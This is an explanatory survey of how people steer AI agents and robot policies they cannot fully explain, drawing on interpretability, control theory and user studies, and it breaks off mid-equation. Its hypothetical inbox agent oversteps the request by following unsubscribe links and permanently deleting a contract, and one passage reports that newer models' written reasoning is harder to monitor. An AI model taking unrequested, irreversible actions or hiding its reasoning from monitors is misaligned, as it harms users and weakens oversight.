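# Human-AI Collaboration: Can Users Steer Learned Systems They Do Not Fully Understand?

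## Steering a learned system: the basic ideas

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task and both influence the result. Researchers in human-computer interaction have discussed versions of it since about 1960, first for scientists at large shared computers, later for office workers with scheduling software, and now for people who hand whole jobs to programs built on large language models. The person steers the system by influencing what it does so that the result matches their goal. Current systems are harder to steer than older software because their behaviour comes from training on data and nobody, including the companies that build them, can fully explain it.

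### Learned systems, policies and agents

A programmer who writes a junk-mail filter by hand might include a rule that any message with the words "you have won" goes to the junk folder. Anyone who reads the rule knows what the filter will do and why. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data instead, so there is no written rule to look up. Its developers collect examples, such as a million messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. A large language model contains billions of these numbers.

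An agent is a learned system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for example by using software or moving a robot arm. It receives an observation, takes an action, observes the result, and continues until the job ends or something stops it. The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action after an observation. The expression $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after observation $o$.

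For an agent built on a language model, the observation is mostly text, such as the user's request, the contents of an open file and the output of the last command. The action is also text, which ordinary software turns into a search, a click or a deleted file. Because the policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, the same request can lead to different actions.

### What developers cannot explain either

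Most people can't explain how their phone works, which does them no harm, partly because someone else can. With a large learned system, even the makers lack a full explanation. They know the training procedure and can print out every number in the model, but they generally can't trace from those numbers why an agent archived one email and left the next one alone.

Interpretability research tries to supply such explanations. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long worked on an agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into components that people can interpret. Over the past year, the team has moved much of its effort to safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,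 Smith and colleagues had announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind in December 2025, away from what they called ambitious reverse-engineering.

One of Lindsey's reasons matters to anyone who watches an agent at work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may therefore be showing less of what happens inside the models.

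Some researchers are far more hopeful. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small computing units that make up a neural network, even in very large models. The field had largely concluded that single neurons were too hard to interpret to be worth studying, because one neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under Cammarata's hypothesis, researchers had misread this evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had research agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish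 passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

Others doubt that this amounts to much yet. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside leading models that anyone understands at under 0.01% (both quoted in MIT Technology Review, as summarised by *Media Monitor*, 2026). Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for understanding. But the results of Tigges and colleagues concern individual parts of a model. A reliable description of each neuron would still not explain how billions of numbers together produce a particular decision about an email, which is the explanation a user would want.

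### The steering loop

Steering runs in a loop of five steps:

1. The user has a goal.
2. The user expresses it.
3. The system acts.
4. The user observes the result.
5. The user corrects the system, which starts the loop again.

Suppose a freelance translator comes back from holiday to 4,000 unread messages and asks an agent to tidy her inbox. She roughly wants to see easily which messages need an answer, and to keep anything she may want later. Things can go wrong before she types a word, because she may not have decided what she wants. For example, she may not have considered whether receipts are clutter, and might not realize she wanted them in view until they are gone.

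A user who tells an agent to "tidy my inbox and get rid of the old newsletters" hasn't said how old is old, or whether the monthly bulletin from her professional association, which carries job offers, counts as a newsletter. If the agent interprets the request differently than she does, it could delete the bulletin. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, describes such gaps as unavoidable. People delegate with short, general instructions, which leave many of the details to the agent's discretion.

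The agent now works through hundreds of messages in a few minutes, searching, labelling and archiving. While it archives the newsletters, it also follows their unsubscribe links, so the translator loses subscriptions she pays for. This is a side effect, an unrequested change that comes with a requested one.

Then she looks at the result, an inbox of sixty messages and a two-line summary. The inbox looks just as tidy if the agent has wrongly archived a client's contract, so she may well miss the error. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents about failure scenarios and found that users considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. The researchers did not test how often people actually catch a failure.

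Suppose she does notice that the contract is missing. She tells the agent to bring back everything from clients, which restores the contract if the agent only archived it. If the agent permanently deleted the message, no instruction will recover it, however she words it.

Some of these failures do much less harm than others. A vague request does little harm if she sees the outcome at once and can undo it, but an error she never sees stays in place even if it would be easy to undo. Each round also takes time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who checked most of an agent's actions and complained that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

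### Three kinds of knowledge

"Understanding the system" can mean several things, and the translator needs very different amounts of each. Functional understanding is knowing how to use a system and what its controls do, such as knowing that archived messages stay searchable or that the agent cannot access her second mailbox. Structural understanding, which interpretability researchers seek, is knowing how a system works inside. Domain knowledge is knowing the subject of the task well enough to state goals and recognise errors. The translator has more of this knowledge than any AI researcher because she knows which client sends contracts under the subject line "hi".

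*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the edited transcript of a public debate, describes an accident that shows how the three differ. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Ben Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all the pictures were unusable. The camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat had simply pointed it at the stage, so it focused on a poster in the background. He could presumably recognise a sharp picture, and a course in optics would not have helped. He lacked one fact about what the camera did when he pointed it. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not telling him, and suggested that the manufacturer might deserve some too, for a design without proper feedback.

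Wexelblat was relying on a mental model, the working idea of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. His model seems to have been that the camera focuses on the scene in front of it, which is nearly right. A mental model can omit or misdescribe everything inside a machine and still be useful, as long as its predictions are correct. Shneiderman's example was the car. The driver turns the key and steps on the pedal, and the car goes, while algorithms under the bonnet adjust the engine to temperature and fuel mixture. Shneiderman did not mind this hidden adaptation as long as the driver could still predict what the car would do.

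This condition is harder to meet with an agent because its actions can vary for the same request. A mental model that the translator built from the agent's work on newsletters may also lead to bad predictions when the agent starts on invoices.

Some writers think control requires more than predicting a system well. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) discuss "meaningful human control", a standard that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. They say it requires people to understand how an AI system makes decisions and to have working means to fix its behaviour, and that effective intervention depends on this understanding. If they mean structural understanding, nobody, including the developers, fully meets the standard for a large language model today. If people only need to predict the system well and catch its mistakes, functional understanding and domain knowledge might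 be enough. Much of the disagreement over whether people can control AI seems to depend on which kind of understanding is required.

### How collaboration became a design goal

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a close partnership between people and computers before the machines it needed existed. It started from a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he spent several hours calculating to put six sets of measurements into the same form, then saw how they compared in a few seconds. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but his conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage. He argued that machines should do the work that can be made routine, while people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria,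 judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer has no procedure.

In terms of the steering loop, Licklider gave the machine much of the acting and left the rest to people. He did not expect this to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that, after a long period of partnership, machines would outdo the human brain at most of what it does. People now disagree about whether collaboration is still worth aiming for.

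His computers also differed from today's agents in how they handled unforeseen cases. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when an unforeseen one arose, the whole process stopped until a person stepped in. A learned agent can usually act even in a case nobody foresaw, so the person now has to notice that the case was unusual without the process stopping.

By the 1990s, researchers were arguing about how much users should delegate to software. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects and get rapid, reversible effects with immediate feedback. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed some 1,500 films as dots on a screen, and users narrowed them down with sliders that updated the display within a tenth of a second. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory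 worked on software agents that learned a user's interests and acted for them. Maes argued that people had too much to keep track of and that, when the load gets too high, they can only delegate. She said she would not want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes regarded agents as a complement to direct manipulation and said that an agent's interface must provide both understanding and control. Users must know what the agent does and what its limits are, and they must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written Maes's slide on these requirements himself, and he accepted that adaptive algorithms might be useful beneath a predictable interface. Their remaining differences were largely about which users and tasks they had in mind. Shneiderman worked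 mostly with professionals and well-ordered data, while Maes worked with untrained users on the disorderly World Wide Web. Shneiderman also repeatedly raised the question of responsibility, which he feared talk of intelligent agents would blur.

Maes also conceded that it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing, and so chose applications in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. That concession has become more important since. When the Media Laboratory's agents did handle money, their instructions were tight. A user of its Kasbah marketplace could tell an agent to sell a music CD, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. An instruction such as "tidy my inbox" sets no such limits, and an agent following it could do serious harm by deleting a contract.

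Two years later, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) combined the two approaches. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the system may take the next step. The paper's twelve principles include weighing the system's uncertainty about the user's goal, asking when the answer is worth the interruption, letting users start and stop the automation easily, and doing less, but correctly, when in doubt. Horvitz applied them in LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted a calendar appointment. The estimate came from a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut waited, asked or went ahead, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week.

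Horvitz derived the point at which a system should act from expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. Let $B$ be what the user gains if the system takes a wanted action instead of leaving it undone, and $H$ what the user loses if it takes an unwanted one. Acting is better than waiting when $pB > (1-p)H$, which puts the threshold at

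$$p^* = \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

In an invented example for the inbox, clearing an unwanted message has a value of 0.2. Wrongly archiving a wanted message has a value of −0.1, because the translator can find it again, while wrongly deleting it has a value of −0.8. The agent should then archive when it is more than one-third sure that she wants the message gone, and delete only when it is more than 80% sure. An agent's level of autonomy, meaning how freely it acts without asking, should therefore depend on how easily the user can undo the action as well as on how good the agent's guesses are.

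LookOut had few ways to go wrong because it could only open a calendar and fill in an appointment. Mittal and colleagues see the wider range of actions systems can take as the main change since then. Earlier systems followed predefined workflows, whereas current agents work from vague instructions on open-ended tasks. Earlier chatbots mostly supplied information and left the work to the user, but in late 2026 agents carry out long jobs with many steps for ordinary users. Coding was an early use. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that users delegated a task to the company's coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August.

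## When feedback can replace understanding

Few people know how a shower valve works, yet nearly everyone can get the water to a comfortable temperature. They feel that it is too cold, turn the tap, feel the water again and turn a little more. Engineers call this process feedback. Each correction depends on the error left after the last one. A short calculation shows how little a person has to know for feedback to work, and why the same person gets scalded when the hot water arrives late.

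### Correcting by the remaining error

Suppose a user wants to bring some quantity $x$ to a target. Let $e$ be the remaining error, meaning the target minus the current value. The user's input is $k$ times the error, and $x$ changes by $g$ times the input, so $k$ is how hard the user reacts and $g$ is how strongly the system responds. Each step moves $x$ by $gke$, which leaves

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - gk)\,e_n.$$

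The error shrinks toward zero when $1-gk$ is between −1 and 1, or equivalently when $gk$ is between 0 and 2. At $gk = 1$, one correction eliminates the error. Between 0 and 1, the error shrinks gradually, and between 1 and 2, the user overshoots but lands closer to the target each time. If the user corrects in the wrong direction, $gk$ is negative and every correction increases the error. With $gk = -0.5$, an error of 10 grows to 15 and then 22.5.

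The user needs to know only the sign and rough size of the effect, not why the system responds as it does. Suppose they guess the effect to be $\hat g$ and choose $k = 1/\hat g$, hoping to close the gap in one step. Then $gk = g/\hat g$, and the error still vanishes as long as the true effect has the same sign as the guess and is less than twice its size. A guess that is too large only slows progress.

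Now suppose the user sees each result one step late and so reacts to the previous error:

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - gk\,e_{n-1}.$$

Trying $e_n = z^n$ gives $z^2 - z + gk = 0$, and the error dies away only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. When $gk$ is between 0 and 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1. Above 1/4 they are complex, and each has size $\sqrt{gk}$. The workable range therefore shrinks to between 0 and 1. With $gk = 1.5$ and a starting error of 10, the delay makes the difference between settling down and running away:

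| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no delay | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Error, one step late | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.25 |

At the second step, the error is already −5, but the user still sees 10 and pushes by another 15. A user who always tries to close the whole visible gap now has no margin, and the swings grow if each push has even slightly more effect than the user thinks. Correcting only half the visible gap each time restores the factor-of-two margin.

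*New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives a conservative rule that also covers effects whose strength varies from step to step. The error shrinks to zero if results arrive at most $d$ steps late, the corrections don't fade to zero, and $gk$ never exceeds $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$. This limit is 0.25 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for two. Late feedback can still work, but the user has to make smaller corrections and wait longer.

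### Four conditions, and where the example stops fitting

The calculation suggests four conditions under which a person can steer something they can't explain:

- The results are visible. The input is a multiple of the error, so an error that nobody sees gets no correction.
- Feedback is fast compared with how quickly the system acts.
- Effects are consistent. The response can be stronger or weaker than the user thinks, within limits, but it can't change direction from one attempt to the next.
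- Errors are reversible. In the calculation, an overshoot to −5 is just a point on the way to 0.

The inbox agent from the previous section can fail on all four because its mistakes may not show, it handles hundreds of messages before the translator looks, its response to the same request varies, and some deletions are permanent. She can reduce these problems without learning anything about neural networks, for example by having the agent archive messages instead of deleting them and stop after the first twenty.

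The one-number example also fails for language models in ways that better settings don't fix. Suppose the translator asks for a more formal version of a letter. She can't set $k$ directly because her input is a phrase, and "a bit more formal" might change the text more than "more formal" does. The model usually writes a new letter instead of adjusting the old one, and its reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so there is no fixed $g$ to estimate. The reply also varies by chance, so the error doesn't settle at zero even if her corrections are right on average.

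Correcting the letter's tone may also change its length or drop a condition from the second paragraph. If she checks only the tone, her feedback can get the tone right while other changes accumulate unnoticed. To avoid this, she needs enough domain knowledge to know which properties of the letter matter.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

The proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) supports a much weaker claim than the title does. The well-known paper considers any "regulator" that tries to keep an outcome steady, from an airport control tower to a brain. A person who steers an AI system is a regulator in this sense. If the title were right and "model" had its usual meaning, that person would need a model of the system in their head. Some readers might take this as a demand for structural understanding, so the result seems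 to contradict the idea that people can steer without much understanding.

The theorem involves the state of the system $S$, the regulator's response $R$, and the outcome $Z$, which $S$ and $R$ determine together. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses a thermostat as its example. $S$ is the random change in outside temperature, $R$ is the heating or cooling, and $Z$ is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy,

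$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose that in some state $s$ a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall, since this makes the distribution more lopsided. The best regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. If it mixes responses that lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one without changing the outcome. Its response is then a fixed function of the state, $R = h(S)$. The 2024 explanation gives an example with three equally likely states, in which the regulator tosses a coin in one of them. It gets the same outcome five times in six, for an entropy of 0.65 bits, which falls to zero without the coin toss.

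Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But if one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives this response meets the definition, though it carries no information about the system. Low entropy is also a strange test of success, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F passes it. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but set these aside as unnecessarily complex.

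The sharpest critic is John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he called the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. One of his objections is that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to work out. This is easy to fix by giving the regulator only some evidence $X$ from which it could infer the state. Even then, the theorem only shows that the best simple regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state and then acted, though it might not do so internally.

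Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator really must hold a model. In his version, information arrives in two parts. The regulator sees $X$, stores a summary $M$, and later sees $Y$, which determines the task it faces. Three further things have to be true:

- The regulator's decisions must be optimal.
- Storage must be costly, so that $M$ holds as little as possible.
- The possible tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would change the best action in at least one of them.

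Then $M$ has to contain exactly the probability of each state of the system given the evidence, $P(S \mid X)$, which most people would call a model.

Someone adjusting the tone of one letter is far from these conditions. They can settle for a good letter rather than the best possible one, they can reread the text instead of remembering it, and they have only one task. Someone who gives an agent newsletters on Monday, invoices on Tuesday and a contract on Wednesday comes closer, and probably does need a richer model. But even the repaired theorem requires only information about the system that could change what the user should do. For the translator, this might be which messages the agent has already handled and which accounts it can access, but it would include the billions of numbers inside the language model only if knowing them would lead her to act differently.

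*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops most of the original theorem's assumptions and so reaches a weaker conclusion. It starts from a set of acceptable states, such as every state in which a room is between 19 and 25°C, and defines a good regulator as something that, from at least some starting points, keeps the state inside that set indefinitely. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's description as much as of the regulator. This is how the paper explains the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

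Conant and Ashby did identify a real weakness of feedback, though, which is that it responds only after an error has occurred. When a cow's blood cools, its brain increases heat production, but the blood has to cool first. In an icy wind, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and heat production rises before the blood cools. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since some variation always remains, and regarded it as a reserve for when anticipation fails. If the translator knows that her agent follows unsubscribe links, she can forbid it before the agent starts, instead of finding out when she loses a subscription. This is functional knowledge of what the agent does, rather than structural knowledge of how it works, and it matters most where errors are hard to reverse.

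### Can any input produce the wanted result?

Feedback also requires that some input would produce the result the user wants. No amount of turning the tap helps if the boiler is off. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested this for language and image models. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the prompts are inputs and a measuring program turns each reply into a value, such as a formality score from 0 to 100%. They then distinguish three properties:

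- The *reachable set* is every value that some sequence of prompts can produce by a given turn, starting from one particular opening of the conversation.
- A model is *controllable* on a range of values if it can reach all of them from every opening.
- A model is *calibrated* if the result follows the request, so that a request for 30% formality produces roughly 30%.

A shower with a mislabelled dial is controllable but badly calibrated. People can still use feedback to set the temperature, as long as turning the dial one way reliably makes the water hotter.

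Nobody can list everything a model might write, so Cheng and colleagues sample. They divide the range into $N$ bins, send randomly chosen requests from one opening, and record which bins the replies fall into. If a bin receives at least a share $p$ of all replies, the chance that $m$ replies all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, they need

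$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)},$$

and at least as many samples as bins. With 100 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 149 samples are enough. They repeat the procedure from many openings and keep only the values that turned up from all of them. In their experiments, "controllable" means approximately that the model can reach a value from at least 90% of openings. The method requires no knowledge of what is inside the model, and it can't explain why a model fails.

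For the text experiments they used three small open models and a simulated user. Some conversations opened with five worked examples and others with none, and they ran for up to five turns. After a wrong answer, an automatic message told the model what was wrong with it. On formality, for instance, the message gave the direction of the error, the value requested and the value produced. This is how much of each range the models turned out to be controllable on when they had the five examples:

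| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 100% | not all | all | all |
| Even or odd number | not all | all | not all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

A model's success on one task was a poor guide to its success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but almost none of the range of word lengths. On the word-length task, it tended to fall back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed from enough openings to miss the standard. Gemma3-4B's entry for even and odd numbers comes from the detailed results. The main text describes its performance on that task as strong.

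Image models did worse. Even FLUX-s, the best of them at counting, was typically off by about 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects. The models also tended to put objects in the centre of the picture, even when the prompt asked for them elsewhere. The main text describes the models as not controllable on colour saturation, while the detailed results report that FLUX-s and SDXL could reach the whole range but that their output had almost no relation to the request, with correlations below 0.1. The difference matters little to a user, who cannot use feedback to correct the saturation if asking for more is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

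The formality conversations are a good test of the four conditions because three of them clearly held. The score was visible, it arrived at once, and a bad reply only meant taking another turn. Yet the models often overshot the target instead of closing in on it. Qwen3-4B could do well. When asked for 25.65%, it wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, was told that this was too informal, and then scored 25.24%. But when asked for 96.31%, it scored 99.72%, and after three more rounds of "too formal" it scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. Its next reply repeated an earlier one word for word. The miss was well within the ten points that the researchers allowed, but in terms of the calculation, the model's response to correction had fallen to about zero.

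Worked examples sometimes widened a model's coverage more than feedback did. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered a wider range of formality with five examples and a single turn than with five turns of feedback and no examples. SmolLM3-3B covered a wider range with the five turns of feedback. Without examples, none of the three models covered the full range within five turns.

The specific failures probably don't carry over well to the systems people use now. The three models are tiny by current standards, and in the same experiments controllability rose with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration on formality improved less. Without examples, even the largest of these models missed by about 25 points on average, against 33 points for random output. The guarantees also apply only to the prompts the researchers sampled, and their simulated user repeated one template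 whatever happened. A person might have changed the wording, or asked for something between the last two attempts. Steerability, meaning how close real users come to the best result a model can produce, also depends on how they express their goals. The finding most likely to last is that people need to check controllability task by task, since the same model can be fully controllable on one simple property and hardly at all on another.

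### Steering an agent that nobody has explained

*GenCtrl* used a program in place of the user, whereas *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested real people, who were told nothing about the agent. Twenty-two pairs played a game in which a cart moves left and right along a line with a pole balanced on top. A policy trained by trial and error moved the cart to keep the pole upright, but the players' goal was to get the cart through a series of gates on alternating sides of the screen. One player, the "influencer", could move and resize two circles that affected the cart. The other, the "coach", could see the gates. The two had to talk to each other, so the researchers could hear what they believed was going on.

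At each step, the software combined the agent's preference for each move with a preference derived from the circles, and chose the move with the strongest combined preference. On about 14% of steps the cart moved at random. Players noticed that they weren't fully in charge. One influencer said "I don't think I control anything", but that influencer's pair went on to pass 103 gates, more than any other pair.

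After 30 minutes, including pauses to talk, 14 of the 22 pairs had reached what Boulard and colleagues considered a good level. The threshold was fairly low, an average of more than one gate in a row before the cart failed. Eight pairs averaged more than three, and the best averaged eleven. Half the pairs knew from the start that an AI controlled the cart, which made no visible difference to their performance.

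The researchers also concluded that 20 of the 22 influencers had gained operating knowledge, meaning a working idea of the circles that they could use to pursue a goal. They based this largely on what the players said, including whether the players felt they were having an effect. At least six of the 20 were not in the 14 successful pairs, so operating knowledge in this sense didn't guarantee good play.

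Much of that knowledge was wrong about the mechanism. Several influencers described the circles as wind or as repelling magnets, because a bigger circle on the left sent the cart to the right. In fact the circles attract the cart, but the pull tips the pole, and the policy then drives the cart the other way to get back under it. The players were wrong about how the circles act on the cart, but they had the sign of $g$ right. Someone who knew only that circles attract the cart would have predicted the wrong direction. Boulard and colleagues suspect that even the full explanation would have confused people, but they didn't test this.

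Good players used the circles in very different ways. The influencer in the best pair found a setting that worked and mostly left it alone, so the cart followed the circles against the agent's own preference on only 5% of steps. In another strong pair, the influencer kept a circle on each side of the cart and guided it across the screen, overriding the agent on 15% of steps. One of the weak pairs overrode it on 18%. Across all pairs, the amount of overriding did not correlate with performance.

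The experiment had no comparison group whose circles stayed fixed, so we can't tell how much of the successful pairs' performance came from steering and how much from a competent agent with a good default. The circles started at a medium size, which by itself kept the cart going longer than small circles, large circles or none. All the weak pairs did better on their first attempt than on later ones because they were still benefiting from this setting. One of them passed twelve gates in a row before touching the controls, then never passed more than one until its final attempt, when it passed three. The experiment also gave no pairs an explanation of how the system worked. It shows that many people can manage without one. Finding out whether an explanation would have helped them requires studies that teach some users how a system works and compare them with others.

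The strongest pairs also spent more time actually playing, about 21 minutes compared with 12 or 13 for the rest. Practice may have made them better, or confused pairs may have paused more often to work out what was happening.

The task was close to ideal for feedback. The cart moved in one dimension and stayed in view unless the players lost, its response was immediate, and a mistake led only to a restart. When the effects became less consistent, players struggled again. Pairs that won three games in a row moved up to a level with slopes and gusts of wind, and they lost 11 of the 15 games that followed such a promotion. Boulard and colleagues expect that showing users what an agent can do will be harder when the task has no physical space to display, as with medical diagnosis and large language models.

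## How control is divided between person and machine

The players in the cart game shared control with a policy, but a fixed rule in the software set how much their commands counted. Researchers call such a rule arbitration. Robotics needs one because a person and a policy may both send commands to the same arm twenty times a second. With an inbox agent, the division is slower and coarser. It covers who writes the plan, who carries out each step and who can change course halfway.

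### Averaging two commands

The usual way to combine two movement commands is a weighted average:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{policy}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{human}}$$

Each command $a$ is a list of numbers for how far the robot's hand should move and turn in each direction. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the policy does.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of choosing $\alpha$. Their robot arm ran a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A person watched and could push a gamepad stick at any time. Without a push, the policy had full control. During a push, one of these rules applied:

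- Takeover sets $\alpha$ to 0, so the person's command replaces the policy's.
- Equal blending sets $\alpha$ to 0.5.
- Agreement weighting makes $\alpha$ depend on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

| Angle between the commands | Policy's share | Person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 60° | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
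| 120° | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 180° (opposite) | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Suppose the policy commands the arm to move left at full speed and the person commands it to move right at full speed. The two commands cancel under equal blending, so the arm stands still. Agreement weighting gives the person 99.75% of the control, so the arm moves right at 99.5% of full speed.

Partial disagreement is harder to handle. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy might steer 45° to the left of it while the person steers 45° to the right. The commands are then 90° apart, so both blending rules weight them equally, and the average sends the arm straight at the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this danger. A user who sees the collision coming can push directly against the policy's direction to back the arm out. Takeover avoids the problem because it doesn't average the two commands.

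### Shared control against either side alone

Fourteen people tried the three rules in simulation, where they put cups on plates and objects into drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They weren't told which rule was active. For comparison, they also controlled the arm entirely by hand, and the policy attempted the tasks by itself.

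| | Robot alone | Person alone | Equal blending | Agreement weighting | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Success on the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Time under human control, simulation | 0% | 100% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 32.2% |
| Time under human control, real arm | 0% | 100% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 44.3% |

Sharing worked because the person and the policy tend to fail at different things. The policy can grasp and place objects, but it may go for the wrong one or stall when the scene differs from its training data. A person immediately sees which object is right, but has trouble using a flat picture to guide a hand that moves and turns in six ways. A few pushes from the person can bring the arm back to a position like those in the policy's training data, and the policy then finishes the job. The person only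 has to notice that the arm is going wrong and know which direction is better.

Equal blending did no better than the person alone in simulation, probably because one task required people to move against the policy for some time, and equal blending cancels the commands when the two oppose each other. Participants also found it about as demanding as working by hand, with workload ratings of 53 and 49 out of 100, compared with 31 and 32 for the other two rules. On the real arm, where people presumably had to oppose the policy for less time, equal blending came close to agreement weighting.

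Takeover had the highest success on the real arm, but agreement weighting had the highest in simulation, where takeover's lead over the person alone was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish which rule is best.

The benefit of sharing control also depends on how well the person and the policy each perform alone. Zhou and colleagues had experts attempt ten altered simulation tasks, on which the policy alone succeeded 15% of the time. The experts succeeded 98.8% of the time by hand and between 92.6% and 97.4% with shared control, but sharing control cut the average time from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. On another set of tasks, the policy alone already completed 91.3% of the steps, and agreement weighting raised this to 94.9%.

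A rule based only on the angle doesn't account for how reliable the policy is at that moment. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds the policy's uncertainty, estimated from how far the current observation is from the training data, and how hard the person pushes. If the scene is completely familiar and the person pushes in the policy's direction at a tenth of full strength, the policy keeps about 96% of the control. At full strength, the person gets practically all of it, even when the two agree. The software calculates these shares separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can correct the height of the hand and leave the rest to the policy.

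Smith and colleagues then retrained the policy on the blended movements. On two real tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds, it succeeded on its own at least 30 percentage points more often than a policy retrained on takeover corrections. The researchers suggest that blending makes corrections smoother and keeps the arm nearer to familiar positions. Two of the researchers made the corrections behind this result. With corrections from 14 novices, blending still did better in three of four comparisons, but both methods improved the policy less.

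### Guessing what the person wants

None of these rules requires the software to know the person's goal. A more ambitious kind of shared control estimates the goal and helps the person reach it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, give the example of a robot arm for someone with a motor impairment, who might be reaching for a large water glass or a small pill bottle. The software starts with a probability for each goal $g$ and updates it after every input:

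$$P(g \mid \text{inputs so far}) \propto P(g)\prod_j P(h_j \mid x_j, g)$$

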